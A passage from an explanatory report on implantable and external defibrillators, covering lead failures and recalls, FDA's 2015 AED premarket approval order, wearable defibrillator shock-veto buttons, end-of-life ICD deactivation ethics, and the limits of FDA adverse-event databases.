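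The number of returned leads implied that 0.8% of Fidelis leads failed within 30 months, but data from about 25,000 patients on Medtronic's remote monitoring network put the figure at 2.3%. Doctors had apparently returned only about a third of the failed leads. The rate for the Sprint Quattro was 0.9%. The difference between the two models was not yet statistically significant, though Medtronic expected it to become so.

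Bracke and van Gelder cite later figures from the same network, in which 9.1% of Fidelis leads had failed after five years. If these are comparable with the earlier figures, about 7% failed in the second 30 months, three times as many as in the first. A one- or two-year trial before the lead went on sale would probably have missed this increase.

| Lead | Implanted worldwide | Yearly failures in pooled studies | Failures in long follow-up |
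|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint Fidelis (Medtronic) | 268,000 | Over 2 percentage points above other leads | 9.1% at 5 years (Medtronic's network); 16.8% at 5 years (Canada) |
| Riata (St. Jude Medical) | 227,000 | 1 percentage point above other leads | 3.3% to 5.2% over a median of 5 years, depending on model (Canada) |
| Three leads that makers did not recall | Not given | 0.29% to 0.45% | Not given |

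The pooled figures come from Providência and colleagues, who combined 17 studies covering nearly 50,000 leads. The long-term figures come from Bracke and van Gelder. The Canadian and Medtronic figures for Fidelis differ partly because researchers define a failure differently. Thinness alone doesn't explain the fractures, because St. Jude's later Durata lead is also thin but did not fail significantly more often than the two thicker leads in the comparison.

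### Leaving the lead or taking it out

Scar tissue grows around a lead and binds it to the vein and heart, so removing the lead can tear either. Medtronic's letter cited rates of 1.4% to 7.3% for death or emergency surgery during extraction. The company's panel of independent physicians advised against removing working Fidelis leads except in unusual cases.

Doctors had seen the danger of removing leads before. Bracke and van Gelder describe an earlier pacemaker lead, the Telectronics Accufix, whose internal wire could break and cause injury. Removing the leads caused more deaths than the broken wires did.

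They also estimate the risk of leaving a Fidelis lead in place. In a typical group of ICD patients, about 2% to 3% a year would die without a working defibrillator. If 3% of leads fail in a year, the chance that a patient has a failed lead and also needs a shock that year is at most 3% × 3%, or 0.09%. The real risk is lower because doctors discover many failures at checkups or after a needless shock. By comparison, one of 308 patients (about 0.3%) died when an experienced center extracted Fidelis leads. A rate based on one death is very uncertain, but on these figures extraction carries at least as much risk of death as three years with the lead.

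The case for replacing the lead is stronger in patients who often need shocks. If 20% of them would die in a year without a working ICD, the same calculation gives a yearly risk of 0.6%. Bracke and van Gelder would also consider replacing the lead in people who depend on pacing or who find it hard to live with a recalled lead.

A doctor can also leave the old lead in the body, disconnect it and implant a new one beside it, which avoids extraction but still requires surgery. In one study, major complications followed 12.7% of procedures that added a lead and 4.9% of those that only replaced the ICD itself. Bracke and van Gelder therefore suggest adding the new lead when the battery runs down and the patient needs an operation anyway. They found no support for then extracting a disconnected lead that isn't infected.

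When a sensing conductor in a Fidelis lead broke, doctors could at first add a separate sensing lead and keep using the Fidelis lead for shocks. Medtronic (2011) withdrew that option and recommended a new high-voltage lead, presumably because a second conductor in the same lead might soon break.

Medtronic's *Sprint Fidelis® Model 6949 Lead Performance* later raised the number of deaths possibly or likely linked to fractures to 13, four of them associated with extraction. The company's panel had reviewed 89 of 107 reports alleging that the lead contributed to a death, most of them from relatives or attorneys. The true number may be higher, because doctors rarely examine an ICD after the patient dies. About 150,000 of the leads remained in US patients in 2009, according to Star Tribune's *13 deaths may be tied to Medtronic device*.

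### Riata

St. Jude Medical recalled its Riata leads in 2011 because of worn insulation. The conductors in these leads run through channels in a silicone body and can slide a little as the lead bends. Over years, they can wear through the silicone from the inside, leaving a loop of wire exposed in the heart or vein.

An exposed conductor may keep working because it has its own thin coating. Most studies found that leads with exposed conductors were no more likely to fail electrically than other leads, although in one Dutch study 10.9% of them failed, compared with 3.5% of the others. Most failures occurred in leads with no exposed conductor, so a lead can be faulty even when an X-ray shows its wires in place.

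When the coating also wears away, a sensing conductor can touch another metal part, producing noise and needless shocks. A high-voltage conductor can short-circuit, so that the current from a shock bypasses the heart. The short circuit may appear only at the several hundred volts of a real shock, so a routine low-voltage test can miss it.

Deaths from lead failures were also hard to count. Robert Hauser and colleagues searched MAUDE, FDA's database of device reports, and linked 22 deaths to failed Riata leads and five to the Sprint Quattro, which Medtronic never recalled. In the Canadian follow-up of 4,358 Riata leads, researchers attributed one death to lead failure. Bracke and van Gelder found no deaths linked to exposed conductors.

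### Alerts for lead noise

A damaged lead often shows signs before the first needless shock. Its electrical resistance may rise, and the ICD may record intervals too short for a human heart to produce. In 2007 Medtronic advised doctors to set the ICD to warn the patient if resistance passed 1,000 ohms, or 1,500 ohms if the patient's normal value was above 700. But a cracked wire may be making good contact when its resistance is tested, and the reading will then look normal.

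Medtronic's later lead integrity alert therefore combines three signs: a jump in resistance, a build-up of very short intervals, and brief bursts of apparent fast rhythm. When two of them appear, the ICD sounds a tone to prompt the patient to visit a clinic. It also requires more fast intervals before it detects a dangerous rhythm, typically 30 of 40 instead of 18 of 24. If noise produces a spike every 130 milliseconds, 18 intervals take 2.3 seconds and 30 take 3.9. The extra 1.6 seconds helps because noise tends to come in short bursts.

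The alerts help considerably but don't prevent every shock. Bracke and van Gelder cite one study in which shocks fell from 69% to 17% (apparently the share of patients with a failing lead who received any), and the average cluster shrank from 13 shocks to three. In another study the reduction was 46%, and clusters of more than five shocks fell by over half. The alert both warns the patient and changes the detection time, and these results don't show how much each contributes.

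The alert is also less useful when a broken lead produces no electrical noise. The MHRA, the UK's device regulator, warned in 2007 that Medtronic's recommended settings might not reveal every fracture, and that any ICD lead can break.

### AEDs that fail during a rescue

An AED may go unused for years while its battery drains and the gel on its pads dries out. Most models test themselves regularly and show a warning light or chirp if something is wrong. These tests find many faults, but they help only if someone notices the warning.

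In *Recalls and Safety Alerts Affecting Automated External Defibrillators* (2006), Jignesh Shah and William Maisel examined FDA records from 1996 to 2005. They counted 52 recalls and alerts, which affected about one in five of the AEDs distributed in that period. They also found 370 deaths in which the manufacturer had confirmed a malfunction. They still judged that AEDs saved far more people than the failures harmed.

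A 2011 study by Lawrence DeLuca and colleagues analyzed more than 40,000 FDA reports from 1993 to 2008 and found 1,150 deaths after failed attempts at defibrillation. Pads and connectors accounted for about a quarter of the failures, and battery power for about another quarter. In 45% of the cases, the software of the automated external defibrillator (AED) recommended a shock, but the hardware failed while charging or delivering it. Many of these patients would have died even with a working AED.

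### Why FDA tightened its review

AEDs were in class III, the strictest risk class, but a 1985 decision let them reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which is less demanding than premarket approval. FDA treated the first AED as a combination of two older products, a class II low-energy defibrillator and a class III arrhythmia detector, and put it in class III. The law lets a device of this kind use 510(k) clearance until FDA specifically calls for premarket approval. In 2003 FDA moved arrhythmia detectors to class II but left AEDs in class III and postponed the decision about them.

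By the time the FDA acted, the record of AEDs had grown much worse. According to DAIC (2015), the agency received about 72,000 reports of malfunctions between January 2005 and September 2014, and manufacturers conducted 111 recalls affecting more than two million devices. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the agency had put the totals at about 45,000 reports and 88 recalls two years earlier.

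Most of the recalls came from problems with purchasing or design controls. A company might accept a batch of faulty parts from a supplier, or change a component without adequately testing the result. FDA inspectors also found a significant number of violations at AED factories.

FDA's main argument was that 510(k) clearance gave it too little control over manufacturing. It explained the difference in the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal:

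- Before a 510(k) clearance, FDA doesn't generally inspect the factory, and it can't usually refuse clearance because of poor manufacturing. Premarket approval requires a full description of the production methods, and FDA (2015) confirmed in a webinar that applications would lead to inspections.
- Under 510(k), a company needs new clearance only for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA said that companies had not had to report many of the changes that later caused recalls. With premarket approval, they need permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.
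- Approved devices come with annual reports, including the number of devices distributed. FDA would then be able to compare malfunctions with the number of AEDs in use.

### What the order covered

FDA issued the order on January 29, 2015, and republished it on February 3 because the first version left out a comment about skin reactions to the pads. The order covered every AED, including hospital defibrillators that can switch to an automated mode. It also covered the accessories an AED needs to read the heart's rhythm or give a shock: batteries, pads, adapters, and the keys that lower the energy for children. It did not cover carrying cases, training pads, or aids for chest compressions.

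New AEDs needed FDA approval before they could be sold. For models already on the market, manufacturers had until May 4, 2015, to tell FDA they would seek approval and until August 3, 2016, to apply. They could keep selling those models while FDA reviewed the application. The deadline for accessories was February 3, 2020, so that owners of older AEDs could keep them running.

FDA expected existing clinical data to be enough for most manufacturers, and pads generally needed only laboratory and animal tests. The order therefore mainly required better manufacturing and called for little new evidence that AEDs save lives.

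### Objections to the order

FDA received 66 comments on its 2013 proposal and a petition to put AEDs in a lower class. Some comments argued that AEDs had already proved their worth, and that the cost of premarket approval would slow innovation and leave fewer devices in public places. Chamoff (2014), in *Special report*, wrote that manufacturers and groups promoting AEDs in schools and fitness centers had asked FDA to reconsider. FDA answered that better quality would reduce recall costs and that it expected enough AEDs to remain available.

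Other critics questioned the evidence because FDA had counted reports without knowing how many AEDs were in use. One analysis found no statistically significant rise in the rate of reports between 2007 and 2011. Two comments said that most reports came from failed self-tests, not failed rescues. FDA accepted that it could not calculate failure rates from its data, but argued that an AED that fails a self-test may be useless when someone needs it, and that some of these failures reveal serious design faults.

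The critics had a point about the trend. In 2013 FDA emphasized that annual reports had more than doubled from 2005 to 2010, but in its final reply it described a "steady rate" of reports. More AEDs in use would produce more reports even if the devices were just as reliable. The recalls are stronger evidence because each one identifies a specific fault, and there had been more than 40 class I or II recalls since the advisory panel met in January 2011.

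A third objection was that failures often come from neglect, such as expired pads and batteries. FDA agreed that training and maintenance mattered, but said its decision rested on design and manufacturing problems. It also rejected a proposal to put professional models in class II, although trained users can more easily recognize a fault and work around it.

In the National Research Center for Women & Families' *Coalition Comments on Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval*, eight consumer and patient organizations supported stricter review but opposed FDA's proposal to give manufacturers 15 extra months.

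### Approvals and withdrawals

The first approval came almost two years after the order. FDA lists approved AEDs from seven manufacturers.

| Manufacturer | Approved models include | First approval |
|---|---|---|
| HeartSine | Samaritan 350P, 360P, 450P | January 2017 |
| ZOLL | AED Plus, AED 3, R Series, X Series | May 2017 |
| Physio-Control | LIFEPAK CR Plus, CR2, 1000, 15 | December 2017 |
| Defibtech | Lifeline and ReviveR | February 2018 |
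| Cardiac Science (now ZOLL) | Powerheart G3, G5 | December 2018 |
| Philips | HeartStart Home, OnSite, FRx, FR3 | June 2019 |
| Avive | Avive AED | October 2022 |

In December 2013 the FDA warned that Philips HeartStart automated external defibrillators (AEDs) made between 2005 and 2012 might fail to deliver a shock. In November 2017 Philips agreed to a court order that barred it from making or distributing AEDs at two facilities until they complied with the law.

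In April 2019 the FDA wrote to manufacturers that had not applied for approval, reminding them that they could no longer sell their AEDs. Owners could keep unapproved AEDs, but the devices would become useless once their pads and batteries expired and nobody could sell replacements.

The accessory deadline therefore largely determined how long older AEDs would last, and FDA postponed it twice. Stryker's *Customer notification* records a first extension to February 2021, which gave health facilities time to change over, and a second to February 2022 because of the pandemic. FDA's *Necessary Automated External Defibrillator Accessories* (2020) justified the second partly by the burden on facilities and manufacturers. In a letter, FDA urged owners to check whether their model had approval and plan a replacement if it didn't. Three professional defibrillators, the Philips MRx, ZOLL M Series and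 LIFEPAK 12, lost support in February 2022, according to the retailer AED.US's *FDA Pre-Market Approval (PMA)*. In November 2022 FDA told accessory makers to stop selling if they had not applied for approval.

### Reports and recalls since

Malfunction reports for prescription AEDs have not fallen. FDA's *TPLC* database, which tracks devices after approval, shows about 13,500 to 16,300 a year from 2021 to 2025. The average of about 14,700 is roughly twice the yearly average from 2005 to 2014. Another 5,945 reports had arrived by mid-2026.

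The recall record looks better. The database lists 25 recalls between early 2021 and May 2026, or about five a year, compared with 11 a year before the order. None was in class I, and only one was in the mildest class.

Failed self-tests were the most commonly reported fault (13,619 reports), followed by failure to power up (11,774). Failure to deliver a shock appeared in 3,360 reports. More than nine in ten reports listed no clinical effect on a patient. The category also includes hospital monitors with an automated mode, which is why 1,231 reports concern pacing, a function public AEDs don't have.

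The fall in recalls fits FDA's expectation that premarket approval would improve manufacturing, but there may also be fewer models on sale, and the pre-2015 totals may cover a wider group of products. The rise in reports could reflect more AEDs, better self-tests or more diligent reporting. Without the number of devices in use, neither trend shows whether a given AED is now more likely to work.

### Tighter review or more devices

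An AED can't save anyone if it is broken, or if it isn't there. If N is the number of AEDs in public places and f is the share that fail when someone needs them, the number that work is:

Working AEDs = N × (1 − f)

If stricter review lowered the share of AEDs that fail from 4% to 1%, the number of working AEDs would increase only if the added cost removed fewer than about 3% of all AEDs. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows the true failure rate. When failures are already uncommon, even a small loss of devices can cancel the gain from making the rest more reliable.

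The case for stricter review is stronger than the formula implies, for two reasons. The AEDs lost first would probably be in places where few people collapse, so losing 3% of the devices would reduce the lives saved by less than 3%. A broken AED can also be worse than none, because rescuers may interrupt chest compressions to try to make it work.

The FDA tried to limit the loss by letting manufacturers sell existing models during review, accepting old clinical data and delaying the accessory deadline. As a result, unapproved AEDs and accessories stayed in use for years. Avive is the only newcomer among the seven approved manufacturers, which might mean that the cost of approval discourages competitors, though seven companies are too few to show this.

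Premarket approval does not guarantee reliability either. ICD leads already required it, and FDA had allowed Medtronic to sell the Sprint Fidelis as a modification of an earlier lead, without a clinical trial of the new design. The Fidelis and Riata leads failed through slow wear inside the body, which a factory inspection would be unlikely to predict. Inspectors are more likely to catch the faulty parts and poorly controlled design changes that caused most AED recalls.

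## The patient's power to stop the device

A broken lead can make an implanted defibrillator (ICD) shock a conscious person a dozen times in a row. Wearable defibrillators have a button that lets the patient stop a shock, but ICDs don't. A person with an ICD can only ask a clinician to switch the shocks off altogether, and most people who do so are dying of something that a shock can't treat.

### Two buttons and a siren

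ZOLL's LifeVest, which FDA approved in 2001, is a vest for people whose risk of a dangerous arrhythmia may be temporary, for example just after a heart attack, or who are waiting for an ICD. It weighs 0.8 kilograms and connects to a monitor at the waist. According to Reek, Burri and colleagues in *The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*, it works in these steps:

1. Four dry electrodes record the heart's signal. The software checks the rate against programmed thresholds and compares the shape of the beats with a stored sample of the wearer's normal rhythm.
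2. If the rhythm looks dangerous, the device vibrates, and then a siren sounds and grows louder.
3. A recorded voice tells the wearer to press the response buttons to delay treatment.
4. If the wearer doesn't, the electrodes release gel, the voice warns bystanders not to touch the patient, and the device gives a shock, typically about 45 seconds after the arrhythmia began.

The LifeVest's two buttons are on opposite sides of the monitor, and the wearer has to hold both at once to pause the countdown to treatment. The countdown resumes if the wearer lets go, so the device can still treat someone who collapses while pressing them.

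Since VF causes unconsciousness within seconds, someone who is still holding down two buttons half a minute into the alarm is not in VF. The buttons therefore serve as a check for responsiveness, which a rescuer performs before using an AED. Holding them is close to proof that blood is reaching the brain, but a wearer may fail to hold them because of VF, deep sleep or a dead hearing aid. Even if the wearer does hold them, a VT that the person tolerates for a minute may still turn into VF.

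A 45-second wait lowers survival by only about four percentage points under the King County formula, even if nobody helps in the meantime. Doctors can set the time to treatment between 25 and 40 seconds for VF and between 60 and 180 seconds for VT.

### The VEST trial

ICDs implanted soon after a heart attack did not reduce total deaths in DINAMIT, so a removable device seemed a sensible way to protect patients during the same weeks. VEST is the only randomized trial of that idea. It enrolled 2,302 people with an ejection fraction of 35% or less within a week of their leaving the hospital (Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues, 2018, *Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction*). Two-thirds received a LifeVest and the usual drugs, and the rest received the drugs alone. ZOLL was the trial's only funder after 2011.

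| Deaths within 90 days | LifeVest (1,524 people) | No device (778 people) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an arrhythmia | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.21) |
| From other causes | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.63 (0.33 to 1.19) |
| From any cause | 3.1% | 4.9% | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.98) |

The main outcome was death from an arrhythmia, and chance could explain the difference between the groups. Until January 2010, the main outcome had been death from any cause, but slow recruitment made the planned 4,506 participants unrealistic. The difference in deaths from any cause looks significant on its own, but not after most corrections for testing several outcomes. Deaths from other causes fell just as much, which is odd because a defibrillator can't prevent them. Either the experts who judged the causes of death misclassified some, which is easy to do when nobody saw the person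 die, or the LifeVest group had fewer deaths from other causes by chance.

Taking the vest off is the simplest way to stop the device, and participants did this far more than they used the buttons. The median participant wore the vest 18 hours a day, but a quarter averaged less than four. Of the 48 people in the LifeVest group who died, only 12 were wearing the vest at the time.

Olgin and colleagues also compared time with the vest on and time with it off. Arrhythmic deaths were 57% less frequent with the vest on, and deaths from any cause were 74% less frequent. If the vest were responsible, the reduction should be larger for arrhythmic deaths, which are the ones it can prevent. The larger reduction in deaths from any cause suggests that people took the vest off when they were already very ill, or that healthier people wore it more.

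### What the buttons prevent

The buttons on a wearable defibrillator seem to stop most of the shocks that a conscious person would otherwise get. The American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator in High-Risk Cardiac Patients* (2015) summarizes a US registry of 2,000 wearers, in which 41 people had 120 episodes of sustained VT or VF. Only 30 of these led to a shock, and in most of the VT episodes the wearer prevented one by using the buttons.

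Veltmann, Winter and colleagues (2020) report on 781 wearers in Germany in *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*. Wearers used the device's buttons to hold off shocks in 24 episodes of sustained VT, while 13 episodes of VT or VF ended in a shock. They also held off shocks in 23 episodes of fast upper-chamber rhythm, and only two such episodes led to a shock. If all 25 of these episodes would otherwise have ended in a shock, the buttons prevented 92% of the inappropriate shocks.

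| Study | Wearers | Time worn per day | Had an appropriate shock | Had an inappropriate shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEST | 1,524 | 18.0 hours (median) | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| US registry (WEARIT-II) | 2,000 | 22.5 hours (median) | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| German centers (WEARIT-II-EUROPE) | 781 | 20.3 hours (mean) | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| German nationwide study (SCD-PROTECT) | 19,598 | 23.4 hours (median) | 1.3% | 0.5% |

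The last row comes from *Sudden cardiac death in newly diagnosed non-ischaemic or ischaemic cardiomyopathy* (Duncker, Marijon and colleagues, 2025). Inappropriate shocks look rare there, but people wore the vest for only about two months. The annualised rate is about 3 per 100 people, similar to the rate for recent transvenous ICDs, which have no buttons for stopping a shock. Electrodes on the skin pick up more interference than electrodes in the heart, so the vest's buttons probably make up for a worse signal.

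Because conscious people can press the buttons to prevent a shock, Duncker and colleagues treat each appropriate shock as equivalent to a sudden cardiac arrest. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, object to equating such shocks with lives saved. As with ICDs, some of the treated rhythms might have stopped on their own. All 20 people in VEST's LifeVest group who had an appropriate shock returned to a normal rhythm, but six of them had died by 90 days. Duncker's definition would also count a shock as a cardiac arrest if the person had slept through the alarm during a harmless run of VT.

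The long wearing times in SCD-PROTECT show that people can tolerate the vest, though the data come from the manufacturer's database. Duncker and colleagues attribute the shorter wearing times in VEST to a protocol that seems not to have allowed the support German wearers normally get. But doctors prescribe the vest to people they expect to use it, while VEST assigned it at random. Only 0.8% of the SCD-PROTECT wearers died, so they may also have been less sick than the VEST group.

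### How the veto fails

A LifeVest gives an inappropriate shock only when the alarms have run their course and the wearer has not stopped the device. The wearer may be asleep, drunk or sedated. A fast heart rhythm can also leave a person awake but too confused to follow the instruction, and a frightened person may press only one of the two buttons. According to Reek and colleagues, about 5% of people prescribed the vest cannot handle it safely.

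A relative can defeat the test by pressing the buttons for someone who has collapsed, so the manufacturer tells families that only the wearer may press them.

Because false alarms are so common, patients may also get into the habit of pressing the buttons by reflex. The VEST participants had 57,451 alarms, or one for every 31 hours of wear, and 30 people received a shock. Nearly one in ten people in the LifeVest group had more than 100 alarms. Half the alarms lasted seven seconds or less, too short to lead to a shock. Pressing by reflex isn't dangerous in VF, because an unconscious person can't keep holding the buttons, but it can delay treatment of a real VT. Fatigue from the alarms may matter more. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* found no effect of false alarms on average daily wearing time, although two of the ten patients who gave up the vest early did so because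 of them. An earlier study that it cites found frequent sleep disturbance and fear of shocks, but also a feeling of security.

Patients can die even after using the veto correctly. In VEST, 69 people held off a shock with the buttons. Three of them received an appropriate shock within a few minutes and died, and a fourth died 12 hours after an appropriate shock. Their rhythms may have worsened after they first held the buttons, in which case an earlier shock might have helped. Or their hearts may have been failing too badly for any shock to save them. Four deaths are too few to tell which explanation is right.

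### Why an ICD has no button

According to Duncker and colleagues, only the wearable device has response buttons. Lack of time is an obvious reason for ICDs not to have them, since an ICD can deliver a shock 10 to 15 seconds after VF begins and a half-minute alarm would delay it. Time is a weaker explanation for slower VT, which the ICDs in one arm of MADIT-RIT waited 60 seconds to treat.

A better reason is that many ICDs can try antitachycardia pacing, which is painless, and the LifeVest can't, so a conscious person with an ICD may never need to refuse a shock for VT. The stakes are also different over ten years with an ICD than over two months with a LifeVest, because someone who fears shocks could keep postponing treatment of a VT that is slowly weakening the heart.

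An implant would also need a separate controller that the patient always carries. That is feasible, since Medtronic once sold an implanted defibrillator whose owners could trigger a shock for atrial fibrillation with a handheld activator. But patients could lose the controller, and a wireless command that blocks a lifesaving shock would need strong protection against misuse. These reasons justify leaving out the button for most people. They are weakest for someone with a broken lead, who knows that the shocks are a mistake and can only wait for help.

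### Turning the shocks off

That help may be a magnet. An ICD contains a sensor that responds to a strong magnet, and on most models a ring magnet held over the implant suspends the detection of fast rhythms but not pacing for a slow heart. Detection normally resumes when someone takes the magnet away, though the response depends on the maker and settings.

The lasting method is for a clinician to turn off the shocks with the programmer, a computer that adjusts the device through the skin. The clinician usually turns off antitachycardia pacing too, but leaves ordinary pacing on. This takes minutes, needs no surgery and doesn't hurt, and the patient feels no different afterward. A clinician can turn the shocks back on if the patient decides to, but if ventricular fibrillation begins while they are off, the patient dies of it.

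### Shocks near death

As people die, falling oxygen and disturbed blood chemistry often produce the fast ventricular rhythms that an ICD treats. In 2014 Annika Kinch Westerdahl and her colleagues in Sweden published a study of the recordings stored in 125 ICDs removed after death. In the last hour of life, 35% of the patients had a ventricular tachyarrhythmia, and 31% received a shock in the last 24 hours. A do-not-resuscitate order means staff shouldn't use a defibrillator, but it doesn't change the ICD's settings. Just over half of the patients had such an order, and 65% of those still had active shock treatment a day before they died.

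Other estimates are lower. *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* cites an analysis of MADIT-II in which 10 of 83 patients with working ICDs (12%) had a shock in their last 24 hours. Among the Japanese patients, 27% had one in their last month. The viewpoint article *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a Dutch study in which the figure for the last month was 9%.

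Some of this spread comes from differences between the patients. About 82% of the Swedish group had their ICD because of an earlier dangerous arrhythmia, which made them more likely to have another. Some also comes from the method, because the Dutch researchers relied on medical records, which miss any shock that nobody wrote down. The Swedish figure is probably the most accurate for its own patients but too high for ICD owners in general.

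### How often doctors switch them off

al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*, reviewed 1,606 patients of one hospital in Leiden who died between 2006 and 2022. Clinicians had switched off the shocks in 42% of them. The rate rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, but it hardly changed after 2015.

A deactivation rate of 100% is not a sensible goal, because nobody can plan for a sudden death. Excluding sudden deaths and deaths of unknown cause raises the Leiden figure to about half. A third of the deactivations took place on the last day of life, leaving plenty of time for shocks before then. In the Japanese study, three people had a shock within a few days of death even though clinicians had switched off their devices.

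Prognosis explains some of the delay. Clinicians had switched off the shocks in 59% of the Leiden patients who died of cancer and 45% of those who died of heart failure, which tends to worsen, improve and worsen again. Al Jaff and colleagues suggest a first hospital stay for heart failure as a good time to discuss this, since about one in six such patients dies within 30 days. Battery replacement is another good time, yet 11% of the Leiden patients had one in their last year of life.

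Patients and clinicians often don't discuss deactivating an implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD). According to *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning*, 27% of patients in a 2004 study had discussed it with a clinician, as had 35% in a 2018 study. In a European survey cited by al Jaff and colleagues, only a quarter of patients knew when they received their ICD that doctors could later switch off its shocks. Clinicians say they lack the time and experience to discuss deactivation, and that it is difficult to predict when someone will die.

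More discussion with patients wouldn't always lead to deactivation. *Octo- and nonagenarians' outlook on life and death*, which surveyed ICD patients in their 80s and 90s, found that up to a third wanted the device active until they died. Two-thirds would want a new battery whatever their age, and half of those would want one even if they were seriously ill. Some may have overestimated how much the ICD could still help them, but others may prefer the chance of more time. The share of patients who made an informed choice would therefore be a better measure of good care than the deactivation rate.

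### The right to refuse

In 2010 the Heart Rhythm Society published a consensus statement on stopping cardiac devices. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. A patient who is able to make decisions may refuse any treatment, even one that keeps them alive.
2. The same right covers a treatment that has already begun. Otherwise accepting an ICD once would mean accepting it for life, and some people would refuse a device that could help them.
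3. An implanted ICD that is ready to shock is a treatment that has already begun.
4. The patient may therefore have it switched off, whether or not they are dying.

US law supports the first two steps. In *Cruzan* (1990), a case about a feeding tube, the Supreme Court assumed that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse lifesaving nutrition. In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), the Court distinguished refusing treatment from assisted suicide, because a person who refuses treatment dies of the disease. Neither case involved a cardiac device.

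The European Heart Rhythm Association's statement, also from 2010, covers only ICDs in patients with an irreversible or terminal illness. It says that it does not promote deactivation and leaves the decision to the patient. Later guidelines recommend discussing deactivation earlier. The 2017 US guideline on ventricular arrhythmias recommends that doctors tell people, before a first ICD or a replacement, that the shocks can be turned off at any time. The 2022 European guideline also recommends informing patients before implantation and again if their health declines.

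### Does switching off resemble killing?

Sending a command to turn off an ICD's shocks is an act that may shorten the patient's life, but so is disconnecting a ventilator, and most doctors and courts accept that a patient may ask for that. Turning off the shocks is even less like killing, because it doesn't cause death by itself. About a quarter of the Leiden patients whose shocks were off lived for more than a month afterward. Another 3% died suddenly or of a recorded fast rhythm, and a shock might have given some of them more time. Patients should hear about this risk before they decide.

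Another objection is that an implant becomes part of the body, so turning it off is more like damaging an organ than ending a treatment. The physician and philosopher Daniel Sulmasy considered this objection in 2008 and argued that a transplanted kidney does become part of the patient, because it grows, repairs itself and needs no outside power or expert control. A device with a battery and a programmer does not meet those criteria. That seems right for an ICD, which on most days only monitors the heart's rhythm.

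Ordinary pacing is the hard case because some people have almost no heartbeat of their own and may die within minutes if a clinician turns their pacemaker off. The Heart Rhythm Society holds that patients have the same right to refuse pacing as shocks. Anyone who rejects this because death follows so quickly has to explain why withdrawing a ventilator is different, since death can follow just as quickly. Still, there are good practical reasons to treat pacing and shocks separately. Pacing is painless, and stopping it can make a dying person more breathless or faint. A patient who wants no more shocks can usually have them turned off without anyone settling the argument about pacing.

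### Clinicians who refuse, and patients who can't decide

Both 2010 statements allow clinicians to refuse to switch off a device on grounds of conscience. The European one extends this right to the manufacturer's representatives, who often bring the programmer. The Heart Rhythm Society adds that the clinician must not abandon the patient and should find a colleague who is willing. This helps only if the colleague arrives in time. Because so many deactivations happen on the last day of life, a night's delay could mean several shocks. A magnet can prevent shocks in the meantime if the staff have one and are willing to use it.

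Patients who have lost the capacity to decide keep the right to refuse, but someone else has to exercise it. Clinicians look first for written instructions and then to a legal representative, who should choose what the patient would have wanted or, if nobody knows, what is best for the patient. *Cruzan* allowed Missouri to require "clear and convincing evidence" of an unconscious patient's wishes, while in England a written refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be signed and witnessed. Such documents seldom mention an ICD, so a family may have to infer the patient's view of shocks from general remarks about not wanting machines.

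A request can also come from a competent patient in distress, perhaps after a night of needless shocks. The patient still has the right to refuse, but the clinician should first explain that new settings or a new lead might end the needless shocks and keep the protection. Because the step is reversible, the clinician can switch the shocks off for a few days while the patient thinks it over, though VF could begin during that time.

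## How device errors are counted

Needless ICD shocks are easier to count than missed VF, because the patient feels the shock and the device stores a recording, whereas if an ICD misses VF in someone asleep at home, the death may look like any other cardiac death. An error rate has to include both kinds of error and the number of chances the device had to make them. FDA's MAUDE database, the source researchers and journalists use most, contains reports of some errors but not the number of devices in use.

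### What enters MAUDE

Manufacturers must tell FDA when they learn that one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. They must also report malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Reporting is voluntary for patients, relatives, bystanders and gyms that own AEDs. Manufacturers can't report events they never hear about, such as a needless shock that a clinic deals with by changing the device's settings.

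FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate rates, track rates over time or compare devices. People still use them in all three ways, and FDA itself cited the growing number of reports on automated external defibrillators when it proposed stricter review of the devices in 2013.

A report doesn't establish that the device was at fault. The number of entries also differs from the number of events, because a hospital and a manufacturer may both report the same failure, and some entries are summaries that each cover many events. Zeitler, Friedman and colleagues (2020) collected two years of reports for *Complications involving the subcutaneous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* and discarded 493 of 2,097 as duplicates or nonclinical events.

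For years, many summaries weren't public. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents to an internal FDA repository since 2016. The program covered about 100 kinds of device, including implantable defibrillators, though companies still had to report deaths in MAUDE, the public database. For surgical staplers, MAUDE held 84 reports of harm, while FDA had received nearly 10,000 through the internal repository, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*.

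A separate exemption, granted in May 2008, covered Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead. According to KFF Health News, the exemption kept 50,000 malfunction reports from public view. That is about one report for every five leads ever implanted, although one lead can generate several reports. FDA promised to open the records. It still cautions on its web page that MAUDE may lack reports made under exemptions before June 2019, which researchers must look for in separate data files.

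In March 2026 FDA announced that a new system called AEMS would replace MAUDE in May, as well as the agency's databases for drugs and vaccines. Combining the databases won't by itself show how many devices are in use.

### The same count, different risks

Suppose two insulin pumps each have 200 reports of serious injury in a year. Pump A has 10,000 users and pump B has 200,000. Pump A is new, and its users call for help so often that its maker learns of half the injuries. Users of pump B mostly sort out problems with their own clinic, so its maker learns of one injury in 40.

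| | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 200 | 200 |
| Users | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Reports per 1,000 users | 20 | 1 |
| Share of injuries reported | 50% | 2.5% |
| Actual injuries | 400 | 8,000 |
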